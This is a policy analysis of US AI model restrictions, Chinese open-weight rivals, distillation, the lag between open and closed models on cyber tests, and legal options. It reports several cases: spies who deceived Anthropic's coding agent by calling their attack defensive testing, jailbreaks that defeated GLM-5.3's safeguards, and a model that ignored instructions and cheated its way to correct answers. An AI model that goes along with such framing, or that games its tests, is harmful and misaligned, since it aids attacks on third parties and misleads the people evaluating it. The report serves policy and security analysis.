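For two weeks, Anthropic's foreign employees could not use their own company's model, Mythos 5. Losing access matters more at an AI developer than at most employers, because staff use each model to help build the next. Mowshowitz describes building models this way as the core business plan in the prospectus, in which Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Any harm from locking researchers out would appear months later, as a weaker or delayed model. The harm was probably small this time, since Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 ready by September. A permanent rule would do much more harm, because foreign researchers would have good reason to work somewhere that lets them use the models they build. American laboratories would then have to choose between hiring them and giving their teams the best tools.

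Compliance costs are hard to estimate, but the work involved is easier to describe. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to establish users' nationality. Thousands of employees may use one business account, and they join, leave and change citizenship, so the developer would have to keep checking. Much of that work costs nearly the same however many customers a company has, so it burdens small firms most.

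Stricter classifiers can lower the quality of the product a developer sells. In the few days before the order, fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions fell back on Opus 4.8, and the classifier that Anthropic added for the model's return flags more harmless coding requests. Its success rate of over 99% refers to the attacks it stops and doesn't measure how much legitimate work it interrupts. Some users complained within days of Fable 5's return that it had got worse, but such complaints can't show whether the classifier or some other change was responsible.

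Revenue totals are also a poor measure of how many customers add a second supplier, because a company can sign up with OpenAI as a precaution and keep spending the same amount with Anthropic. DoorDash, the food-delivery company, gave House investigators the most useful evidence on how hard it is to switch. It estimated that replacing one Chinese model built into a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most of its other uses almost immediately. If American models are as easy to replace, most customers can stay with the best model until they lose access to it. But companies whose products are built tightly around one model have the strongest reason to choose a supplier they trust to stay available.

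### What two House committees found

On 20 November 2026 Andrew Garbarino, chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, and John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Both are Republicans who want the federal government to back American alternatives. In the press release, the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), they accuse China of trying to get American companies "addicted" to its models. They consulted leading American AI developers, who would gain if customers avoided Chinese rivals, and part of their evidence is in a classified annex that outsiders cannot check.

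The committees obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the programming tool Cursor, which let them describe in unusual detail how these companies use Chinese models. Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) summarises the findings. Airbnb runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, and one of them handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those that cost it at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. This became public only when an independent developer recognised the Moonshot model.

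Three companies are too few to show how common this is, and the chairmen call them "illustrative, not exhaustive". For the wider market, they cite Chinese models' 41% share of a year's downloads from the leading site for open models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Downloads are a poor measure of use, because an unused copy counts as much as the one behind Airbnb's assistant, and nobody downloads Claude or GPT. OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, provides a better indicator because it records how much text each model processes. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* reports that the three most-used models on OpenRouter in October were all Chinese. But OpenRouter probably attracts customers who shop around on price, while many large companies buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

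The chairmen's second finding is that the United States has no open-weight model that matches the Chinese ones on price and performance. American developers publish some, including Meta's Muse Glimmer, Nvidia's Nemotron and Inkling from the start-up Thinking Machines, but the best of them came tenth in the independent ranking the committees used, behind six Chinese models. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and champions open models, found an open model that scored two points below Fable 5 on a general index of ability at 30% of the price. Fable 5's score included answers from the weaker model it falls back to, so its safeguards may partly explain why the gap is narrow.

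A better model can cost less overall despite a higher price per token, because it may need fewer attempts. According to Quartz (2026), DoorDash's AI laboratory posted that both Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Fable 5 performed better and cost less than the Anthropic models it had used before. DoorDash gives lower-level work to Kimi and also uses leading American models, so at least for DoorDash, Chinese and American models are not simply substitutes.

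The chairmen's third finding concerns copying, and their fourth concerns dependence. They quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who described China's approach as combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", and they compare the result to Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress later paid $5 billion to remove from American networks. In *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies agrees that China is using state money to eliminate competition. The Huawei comparison is only partly right, because Airbnb and DoorDash run the models on hardware in the United States and have paid the Chinese developers nothing, and a downloaded model keeps working whatever its developer does later. But a model can also end up inside other products under new names, as Composer 2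 shows, which makes it harder to trace than telecoms equipment.

The committees' fifth finding is that the risks grow as Chinese models become more capable. They cite researchers who found that some of these models write less secure code when a prompt mentions politically sensitive topics. They also cite a test in which someone removed most of the safeguards from the newest open-weight model from Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, for about $4,400. The committees also found a Chinese military tender that called for DeepSeek's models. The tender is weak evidence against the models themselves, since any army can download an American open-weight model too.

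### Do controls hand markets to Chinese rivals?

A company that buys a closed American model pays more and expects better results. Since June, it has also had to consider that it could suddenly lose access to the model, which can't happen with a model it has downloaded. According to this argument, some buyers will settle for a slightly weaker Chinese model, build their products around it and stay with it. The Chinese developer then gains users, feedback and a reputation, while the American developer has less money for its next model.

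Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that tighter rules in the United States and other Western countries could let competitors elsewhere innovate and expand faster, according to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026). Lauryn Williams fears that the American bet on frontier models is already losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative (*China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, CSIS, 2026). If she is right, reliability is one of the few advantages American developers could still offer over cheap rivals, and the June order damaged it.

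The House evidence does not show that this has happened. The committees began their investigation in April, two months before the order, so American companies were adopting Chinese models before Washington had withdrawn anything. In a July letter, the chairmen attributed the choice to capability, cost and customisation (House Select Committee on China, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI*, 2026). The three companies are also American, while the order was aimed at foreigners, who have more reason to fear another one. Comparing Anthropic's sales to foreign customers before and after June would be a much better test, but the revenue figures above combine foreign and American sales.

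Buyers who move to Chinese models still face political risk. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Beijing can withhold future models but not one a customer has already downloaded, while Washington can cut off a closed American model that is already in use. In this one respect, a Chinese model is safer for a product that has to run for years on a model that is good enough. This advantage is smaller for a company that always needs the best model.

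Supporters of controls reply that America's lead is worth protecting even at some cost in sales. Yusuf Mahmood, a witness before the Select Committee in April, estimated that Chinese developers were about seven months behind and attributed much of their progress to theft. The lead also lets Anthropic charge more than its rivals. But it comes from research, computing power and secret weights. Turning away paying customers protects none of these, and it reduces the revenue Anthropic needs to pay for the roughly $800 billion of computing it has committed to buy, by Mowshowitz's count. A control that prevents theft of the weights protects the lead much more directly than one that stops a Canadian company from using the model.

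### Copying a model through its answers

The exception is distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers and so does not need to steal the weights. Ten billion tokens of answers from Fable 5 would cost $500,000 at the launch price of $50 per million tokens given by FutureSearch, plus a smaller amount for the questions. A leading model will soon cost more than a billion dollars to train. The copy would not match the original in everything, but the rival could save on research and undercut the company that paid for it.

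Bot Mutiny reports that, in a joint advisory on 8 September, the NSA, CISA and the FBI assessed that six leading Chinese developers had run industrial-scale distillation campaigns against American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. According to the chairmen, the developers concealed themselves with fraudulent accounts and networks of proxies, computers that disguise where a request comes from.

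This is good evidence that copying took place, but weaker evidence for the chairmen's claim that "much" of China's apparent progress depends on it. Showing that would require training the same model without the copied answers and measuring the difference. Chinese laboratories can also buy good training data openly. The chairmen cite a Forbes report that American data-labelling firms earn about $500 million a year selling it to them, though the committees did not confirm the figure. Restricting access to American models would not stop these sales.

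Distillation is a strong reason to guard access to models, but it does little to justify an order like June's. Anthropic already did not sell to China, so the copiers had to lie about who they were. A rule against foreign users would stop them only if Anthropic could detect the lie, in which case it could already block them under its own terms. Anthropic would do better to look for accounts that send suspicious volumes of similar questions and to share what it learns with OpenAI and Google, since a copier blocked by one company can try another. The government could help by passing on intelligence about false accounts and penalising the companies behind them.

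A delay before release also holds back a developer's imitators. During the 13 days when only 20 approved partners could use OpenAI's model, OpenAI lost sales, but nobody else could distil the model. A short review therefore harms competitiveness less than the lost sales suggest. An order that withdraws a model after launch, however, doesn't stop rivals from using the answers they have already collected.

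### Could a safety review help sales?

Banks and hospitals often want an independent check before they buy software that could harm them. A government review might therefore attract cautious customers to American models, especially if Chinese competitors had no equivalent. OpenAI's revenue rose sharply after GPT-5.6 completed its review, so the process evidently did not deter buyers. The increase does not show that the review attracted them, because GPT-5.6 was also a better product.

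A review currently does little to help developers sell a model. The framework is secret, so customers can't know what a model had to pass, and Fable 5 went off sale even though the government had tested it before launch. A published standard would be more useful to buyers, as would some assurance that models meeting it will stay on sale.

### The policy of exporting American AI

The Trump administration had promised the opposite of what it did in June. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, called for exporting the whole American AI "technology stack" (chips, models, software, applications and standards) to friendly countries, and warned that they would otherwise turn to America's rivals. An executive order signed the same day required the Commerce Department to set up an export programme. Groups of companies propose complete packages, from data centres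 to finished applications, and the government supports those it selects with financing and diplomacy.

Eleven months later, Commerce directed Anthropic to stop supplying its two best models to the same countries. The two policies do not strictly contradict each other, because the plan also called for the government to test frontier models for national security risks, and packages under the order must comply with export controls. The United States has long treated weapons and aircraft the same way, selling most of them abroad while holding back the most dangerous.

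The way Commerce used the control conflicts with the plan, which separates allies from adversaries. Lutnick's letter put the same restrictions on customers in Canada as on those in China. It also made the packages harder to sell. A foreign ministry that buys American chips would keep them if Washington later restricted access, but it might lose the model that made them worth buying. American salespeople now have to explain why that will not happen, without a written guarantee to show. Exempting the export programme's customers from future orders, except where there is evidence of misuse, would remove much of the problem with little loss of security.

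The plan also encouraged American open-weight models. Garbarino and Moolenaar are asking for much the same, including federal computing power for the companies that build them. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a safe harbour, a legal protection for developers who publish weights. Such models could win back customers who care about price and control. However, the chairmen worry that safeguards can be cheaply removed from Z.ai's model, and the same would be true of an American one. Its developer could not withdraw it either. Anyone running a commercially successful open-weight programme would therefore have to decide how much hacking ability to publish, and that decision would get harder as the models got better at programming.

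### Who bears the cost at home

The largest laboratories bear most of the direct costs, because only they build models capable enough to require review, but they can also afford them. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz, and could have waited out a much longer shutdown. Smaller developers stay outside the framework and may gain customers when a leading model is delayed. They would lose that advantage if the government extended nationality checks or review to weaker models, since a start-up has fewer sales to spread the cost over.

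Companies that build on these models are more exposed than Anthropic. Legion LegalTech, which sued over the June order, told the court that losing Fable 5 threatened its existence. That may have been an exaggeration so soon after the launch, but a small company with one product cannot absorb the loss of a key supplier the way Anthropic absorbed the loss of one model. Legion also had no part in the talks that decided when the model would return.

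Early access creates another divide, between competitors of similar size. About 20 partners had GPT-5.6 for 13 days before everyone else. That is a modest head start, but OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra only eight weeks after GPT-5.6. If every new model came at that pace with the same delay, the chosen firms would have a better tool than their rivals for almost a quarter of the time. A security company's advantage can last longer, because it may keep access to a version the public never gets. The government does not publish the lists of chosen firms, so a rival that loses a contract may not know that the winner had early access.

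Measures against Chinese models would impose costs on companies that chose them to save money. The chairmen want to keep these models out of federal contract work and high-risk parts of critical infrastructure, and the administration is considering making companies disclose their use of Chinese models. *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes experts who warn that such pressure will raise costs for American businesses and consumers. China has an interest in making this argument, but the chairmen's own findings support the point about cost. DoorDash could probably pay for six months of work to replace a model, but the same work might take most of the engineers at a start-up that competes with it.

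## How long does a restriction last once open models catch up?

A restriction on a closed model keeps its abilities from attackers only until another developer publishes the weights of a comparable model. For hacking ability, that has lately taken four to seven months. In October 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which did about as well in British tests as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June and offers only to vetted partners. Moonshot published the weights in November. No American restriction on Mythos 5 could have prevented that, so the value of a restriction depends on what defenders fix in the meantime.

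### Why nobody can recall a published model

The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse and stop it. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a spying campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The spies told Anthropic's coding agent that it was doing defensive security testing, then used it against about thirty organisations. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Anthropic could see this because the agent ran on Anthropic's service. If the spies had run an open-weight model on their own computers, no developer could have noticed.

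AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that a developer who publishes weights gives up this control permanently. Removing the file from a download site doesn't affect copies people already have.

A licence doesn't help much either, because ransomware gangs will ignore terms that a company would follow to avoid being sued. Moonshot released Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro, under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

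### What a few months are worth

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a new closed model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software. Chosen defenders get the model first, and attackers get an equally good one when somebody publishes one. Each month the defenders fix a constant share of the remaining flaws, and a flaw counts as fixed once users have installed the patch. The table shows how many flaws are left when attackers get their model.

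| Share fixed each month | Left after 4 months | Left after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 815 | 698 |
| 10% | 656 | 478 |
| 20% | 410 | 210 |

Without the restriction, attackers could have started exploiting all 1,000 flaws on the first day. If the restriction gives defenders a four-month lead and they fix 5% of the remaining flaws each month, attackers start with 815, so the restriction helps only a little. Three more months would remove about 120 more flaws. Doubling the monthly rate to 10% would remove about 160 more within the original four. If defenders are slow, a government may therefore gain more by paying people to write and install patches than by holding a model back for longer.

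The illustration also shows why the June withdrawal was a poor way to buy time. Delay helps only if defenders use the model while attackers cannot, and for much of those 19 days most defenders couldn't use Mythos 5 or Fable 5 either.

Open-source maintainers seem to fix flaws more slowly than the 5% a month in the slowest row. At that rate, about 30% of the flaws would be fixed after seven months. By 2 November, almost seven months after Project Glasswing began, maintainers had patched only 12% of the open-source flaws reported to them from Anthropic's scans, and not every user had installed those patches. The comparison is a little unfair because some of the reports were recent. Large vendors fixed their own code much faster.

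The arithmetic leaves out the new flaws that programmers keep writing and the fact that an attacker may need only one of the 815. It also leaves out the flaws that newer closed models will find and the earlier one missed, which give defenders more to fix but also another head start.

### Kimi K3 in July

UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American testing bodies, published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, a week after Moonshot released the model and a few days before its weights were due. The assessment used ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

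| Test | GLM-5.2, previous best open-weight model | Kimi K3 | Best closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% on average |
| Flaws on which it achieved full code execution | | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the simulated network | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on the network | | 1 in 10 | Up to 7 in 10 |

The 76% average comes from *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). ExploitBench gives credit for intermediate steps, so Kimi K3 could score 32% without ever taking full control.

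For an attacker choosing between Kimi K3 and the closed models in July, the practical gap was smaller than the gap in the table. As in its other tests, CAISI switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards, so an ordinary customer of OpenAI or Anthropic would have got less help from them. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks.

The samples are also small. One success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%. The testers based their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone, so they gave its estimate a wider margin of error than those of the other models. The test network had no defenders and included a deliberate way in.

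Even so, one complete attack showed that closed models were no longer the only ones that could take over a small, weakly defended network. Closed models were still far ahead at writing exploits.

### GLM-5.3 in August

Much of that lead disappeared within weeks. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August and reported a score of 54.4% on ExploitBench, against 78.0% for Mythos 5, according to Baptista and Chen. Mythos Preview had scored 57.2 when CAISI tested it, so on this measure an open-weight model had almost caught up with the model Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release in April. In a separate timed test of attack development, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks in six hours and Mythos 5 completed 247.

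Those were the developer's own figures, but outside tests broadly support them. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, which fits a rise from 24% to 54.4%. In September, CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security company Irregular. This was Irregular's best result for an open model, though the leading closed models did better.

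Irregular also found that the model repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests, and Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, attributes some of the model's correct answers to cheating. A model that takes a forbidden shortcut may get credit for a skill it lacks, so some scores could be too high. Ignoring instructions would be a bigger problem for a penetration tester who has to stay within agreed limits than for a criminal.

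Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. It then published them under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. This was a shorter version of Anthropic's approach with Glasswing. In the illustration above, a rate of 5% a month would fix about 25 of 1,000 flaws in two weeks.

The safeguards that Z.ai added in the meantime were weak. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past them with simple techniques in 64 to 100% of simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Anthropic's models with safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and gains if customers regard open models as dangerous. A high bypass rate also doesn't mean that many of the attacks would be useful. But stronger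 safeguards from Z.ai would hardly matter, since a determined user can remove them.

### The gap in December

In the latest test, an open-weight model performed about as well as a closed model that was four months old. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compares the two on three new simulated networks with stronger security than The Last Ones. On a small company network called Doing Life, Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 only came close. These differences are too small to show which model is better. Each successful attack by Kimi cost about $42, and it refused none of the tasks.

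Neither model got through Zero Energy, the hardest of the three networks. GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September, had got through it in every completed run, so in early December the closed models still had at least a three-month lead on that test.

Different methods give slightly different lags:

| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model at the same level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June) | AISI's short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | 4 months |
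| GLM-5.2 (June) | AISI's simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 (August) | ExploitBench, on Z.ai's figure | Claude Mythos Preview (April), slightly ahead | About 4 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October) | AISI's new simulated networks | Claude Mythos 5 (June) | 4 months, or 5 to the release of the weights |

In July AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In December it judged that the gap had "broadly held". Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months, given in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, sounds longer. But *The Epoch Brief* of 23 October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) explains that this estimate compares "today's" best open-weight model with closed models from six to seven months earlier, which means March or April. The open model,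 GLM-5.3, had come out in August, so counting from release to release gives a gap close to AISI's range.

Even with a steady gap, open-weight models are quickly becoming more dangerous. In July AISI warned that it could not predict from its estimate whether open models would repeat the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. One open model had done so by December. If the same lag applies to GPT-6 Astra and its November successor, open-weight models would reach their level between January and June 2027. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027.

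These few cases also show no sign that restricting a model makes open models take longer to catch up. Anyone could buy Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and open models matched them in four to seven months. Mythos Preview never went on general sale, and GLM-5.3 came close to it on ExploitBench in about four months. Anthropic's restriction may have made Mythos Preview harder to copy, and it did limit who could use such a model during those months.

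### When the fix gives away the flaw

A lead of several months helps defenders with flaws they fix before attackers catch up, but much less with flaws they fix afterwards, because attackers can now turn a fix into an attack within days.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a test on Firefox, whose source code is public. Mozilla often publishes a fix in that code before the updated browser reaches users, which gives attackers time to exploit the flaw. The Epoch AI researchers gave GLM-5.3 only information that was public when each version of the browser came out. The model read the pending fixes, worked out which flaws they repaired and built a web page that exploited one of them. Opening the page in Firefox would have been enough to send the attacker a file from the user's computer.

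The attack worked on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours. None of the companies hosting the model, including Z.ai, blocked the work.

An attack cost $1,000 only after everything was ready. Ament and colleagues spent over $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including a realistic offline test environment, so a lone criminal could not repeat it for $1,000. Reading a published fix was also not always enough. Firefox's other protections often stopped the attack, and on the most recent versions the model had to combine the published flaw with another that Mozilla did not know about. The researchers reported this second flaw, and Mozilla fixed it on 27 October, which should make such attacks harder. A similar effort against Chrome cost about $100,000 and failed.

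Even with these limits, the experiment suggests that early access can now achieve less than it did. In the six months after Glasswing began, attacks on its members' products did not rise with the number of published flaws. For most of that time, few attackers can have had a model that could turn those flaws into attacks, but now anyone can download one. Firefox and Chrome release updates every week, which is slow compared with an attack that takes 12 hours to build.

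Ament and colleagues recommend keeping security fixes out of public code until the update is ready to ship, and moving updates from testing to users faster. Mozilla can do both more easily than a small project whose volunteers discuss every change in public. Keeping source code secret offers only limited protection, because Anthropic has shown that Mythos can work out fixes from finished Windows programs. No one has yet tested whether open-weight models can do this too.

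### Is the model the right thing to restrict?

To carry out an attack, a model needs a harness, the software that gives it tools, stores what it has learned and directs its next step. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) argue in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* that hacking ability comes from the model and its harness together, so a government that restricts only the model controls only part of that ability.

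In the main experiment, researchers planted nine flaws in a program of about 550 lines and tested a very small open-weight model with 1.2 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. With a full harness, which included pattern-matching rules, prepared test inputs and a tool that detects memory errors, the system found all nine flaws in about four minutes on a laptop. Without the handmade parts, the model pointed to two of the faulty lines but could not trigger any of the flaws.

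This is poor evidence that weak models are dangerous, and Riegler and colleagues don't claim that it is. Conventional tools did nearly all the work, and the researchers had developed the harness against these same nine flaws. They also say they cannot conclude that the harness matters more than the model, because they never varied the model's size.

A system called AgentFlow automatically searched for better harnesses for an open-weight model. It found ten previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser, including two that let an attacker escape its protective sandbox. The search ran on 192 AI chips for a week, which a state could manage but most criminals could not. In a separate comparison on 89 tasks, a single frontier model's success rate ranged from 20% to 80% depending on the harness.

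This suggests that a published model can become more dangerous after its release without any change to its weights, as people build better harnesses for it. A test on release day therefore gives only a lower bound on what the model can do. AISI says its own results probably understate open models slightly because it did little to get the best performance from them. The true lag may be a little shorter than four to seven months for an attacker who puts in more effort.

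Riegler and colleagues accept that restrictions gain time but argue that it is less than it looks, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on AISI's expert tasks within weeks. In their view, restricting one model delays particular attacks on particular products but not the arrival of this class of ability.

The answer is only partly convincing. GPT-5.5 was a closed model, so OpenAI could screen requests and ban users, and its release did not give attackers the same ability. It was also much worse than Mythos Preview at writing exploits. The length of the restriction's effect should be measured to the arrival of an unscreened model, which for exploit writing came in August. That gives four months, which is short but longer than a comparison between two closed models suggests.

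Another objection is that most attackers lack the skill to build a good harness, so restricting the best models still stops most of them. Riegler and colleagues reply that policy is mainly concerned with states and organised criminals, who have the skill, and that everyone else can use a harness once somebody publishes it. Tests by Britain's AISI support them on this point, because AISI did not have to modify Kimi K3.1 Pro or trick it into cooperating.

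### What American law can still reach

U.S. export law does little to restrict model weights once they are public. The export regulations generally do not cover published software and technology, and Z.ai and Moonshot are Chinese companies publishing from China. An is-informed letter like the one Lutnick sent Anthropic would give them little reason to take their weights down.

Commerce has more power over American developers. It could amend its rules so that some weights remain controlled even after someone posts them online, as the regulations already do for certain computer files for making guns. Such a rule could deter Meta or Nvidia from publishing a dangerous model, but Commerce could not retrieve one that was already out.

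A rule against publishing would also raise a free-speech problem. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court agreed that code is speech but upheld an order against a website that had posted a program for unlocking DVDs. It reasoned that the order targeted what the program did rather than any idea it expressed.

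The government would have a better case for restricting the publication of model weights than of source code. Nobody can learn a programmer's ideas by reading billions of numbers, and the government would be restricting the weights because of what they do when a computer runs them. But a researcher who publishes weights so that others can study them could reasonably call that scientific communication, and courts are especially suspicious of bans that apply before publication. A rule limited to models that pass a stated threshold of hacking ability would be easier to defend than a general ban on publishing large models.

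The Supreme Court has also made it harder for agencies to use old laws for new purposes. In *Loper Bright* (2024), it told judges to interpret statutes without deferring to the agencies that apply them. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), it required agencies to have clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance. Commerce would have to persuade a court that a 2018 law on exports lets it decide which AI models Americans may publish. The government would have better odds with a new statute. In January 2025, the Court upheld the law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the American market, largely because Congress had acted on a specific national-security concern.

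Officials have more influence over the businesses around a published model. Hugging Face, which hosts many of these files, is an American company and would have to obey a lawful order to remove one, but copies would remain on other sites. The Commerce Department can also ban technology from foreign adversaries, as it did in 2024 with antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. A similar ban on Chinese models would affect companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash. Washington appears to have already sanctioned Chinese developers themselves, since Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports the Chinese commerce ministry's objection.

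Another option is to control access to the computers that run these models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up about 1,400 gigabytes when compressed to half a byte per parameter. Few criminals own hardware that can run it, so many would have to rent the hardware, and the government could require cloud companies to check who their customers are. Those checks would do less to restrict GLM-5.3, which has 320 billion parameters, takes up about 160 gigabytes at the same compression, and fits on a single powerful server. Limits on selling chips to China may slow the development of the next Chinese model, but they have no effect on one that people have already downloaded.

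Nearly all these measures are most effective at restricting people who obey the law. A ban on Chinese models, for example, would take a cheap, private tool away from American security teams, while attackers would keep theirs.

### China's draft export rules

The Chinese government is better placed than Washington to stop the next release, and it has begun writing rules that might do so. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries issued Announcement No. 48, a draft revision of China's list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) counts 40 additions, 23 of them in AI. Of the 40, 14 would be prohibited and 26 would need a licence.

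Two parts of the draft matter most for models that find and exploit vulnerabilities. One covers the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations or containing more than 2 trillion parameters. The other covers offensive cyber tools. According to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026), it would ban exports of technology that generates malicious code and restrict exports of technology that discovers vulnerabilities.

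The draft also has a provision, already in force, that requires companies to register specified exports in advance until the final list is ready. This lets the ministries see planned exports, and perhaps pressure a developer informally, before they have the power to block them.

China's commerce ministry plays down the revision, calling it routine and not directed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*. Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) stress that companies can still export restricted technologies if they follow the rules. The article also mentions a proposed ban on exporting the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, which suggests that the ministries are at least as concerned about China's own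 secrets as about hackers abroad.

The consultation ended on 15 November, and there was no sign of a final version by early December. China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026), written for foreign companies in early November, describes the controls as proposals that could affect access to Chinese technology.

If the size limit became final as drafted, it would cover a model like Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, well above the limit. It would not clearly cover GLM-5.3, which is much better at writing exploits but has less than a sixth of the permitted number of parameters. GLM-5.3 is probably also under the computing limit of 10^26 operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. Even if every parameter were active for every token, Z.ai could have trained the model on about 50 trillion tokens before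 reaching that limit.

A size limit has the same weakness as the computing threshold in California's SB 1047. It would restrict the larger model, which failed to achieve full code execution on any of the 41 ExploitBench flaws, and probably exempt the smaller one that broke into six versions of Firefox. Moonshot could also avoid the limit by making its next model slightly smaller.

The cyber provisions could close this gap, depending on how officials read them. GLM-5.3 can generate malicious code, as can almost any good programming model. If the ban covered every model with that ability, it would end most Chinese open-weight releases. That would be an odd result for the Chinese government, since the country's developers have won customers around the world by giving their models away. A ban that covered only products built for hacking would miss the general-purpose models that do the most to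 spread the ability. Officials would also have to decide that posting weights on a public website counts as exporting them.

The registration duty has not stopped such releases so far. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, after the announcement, and AISI found the model level with Mythos 5.

Strict enforcement by Beijing would lengthen the lead that American restrictions depend on, since most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. It would also deny future models to allied governments that want one as a fallback, and leave Chinese agencies with hacking models that nobody outside China could test. Beijing can revoke an ordinary export licence when circumstances change, but revoking a licence to publish weights achieves nothing once the developer has published them.

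## What rules are proposed instead of case-by-case decisions?

In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick forced two models off the market with a private letter that cited no published standard and explained little. Several proposals, none of them law, would replace such letters with rules that developers could read in advance. Most would make government decisions more predictable for American developers, but under nearly all of them a hospital in an allied country could still lose access to a model overnight.

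*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in Congress. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The FRONTIER Act, which the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan has revised since July, would rely on independent organisations to check developers and set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two House Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

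A fourth bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, covers emergencies. Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced it in July with Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). Developers of the most powerful systems would have to be able to slow them down or shut them off. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order either step after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence.

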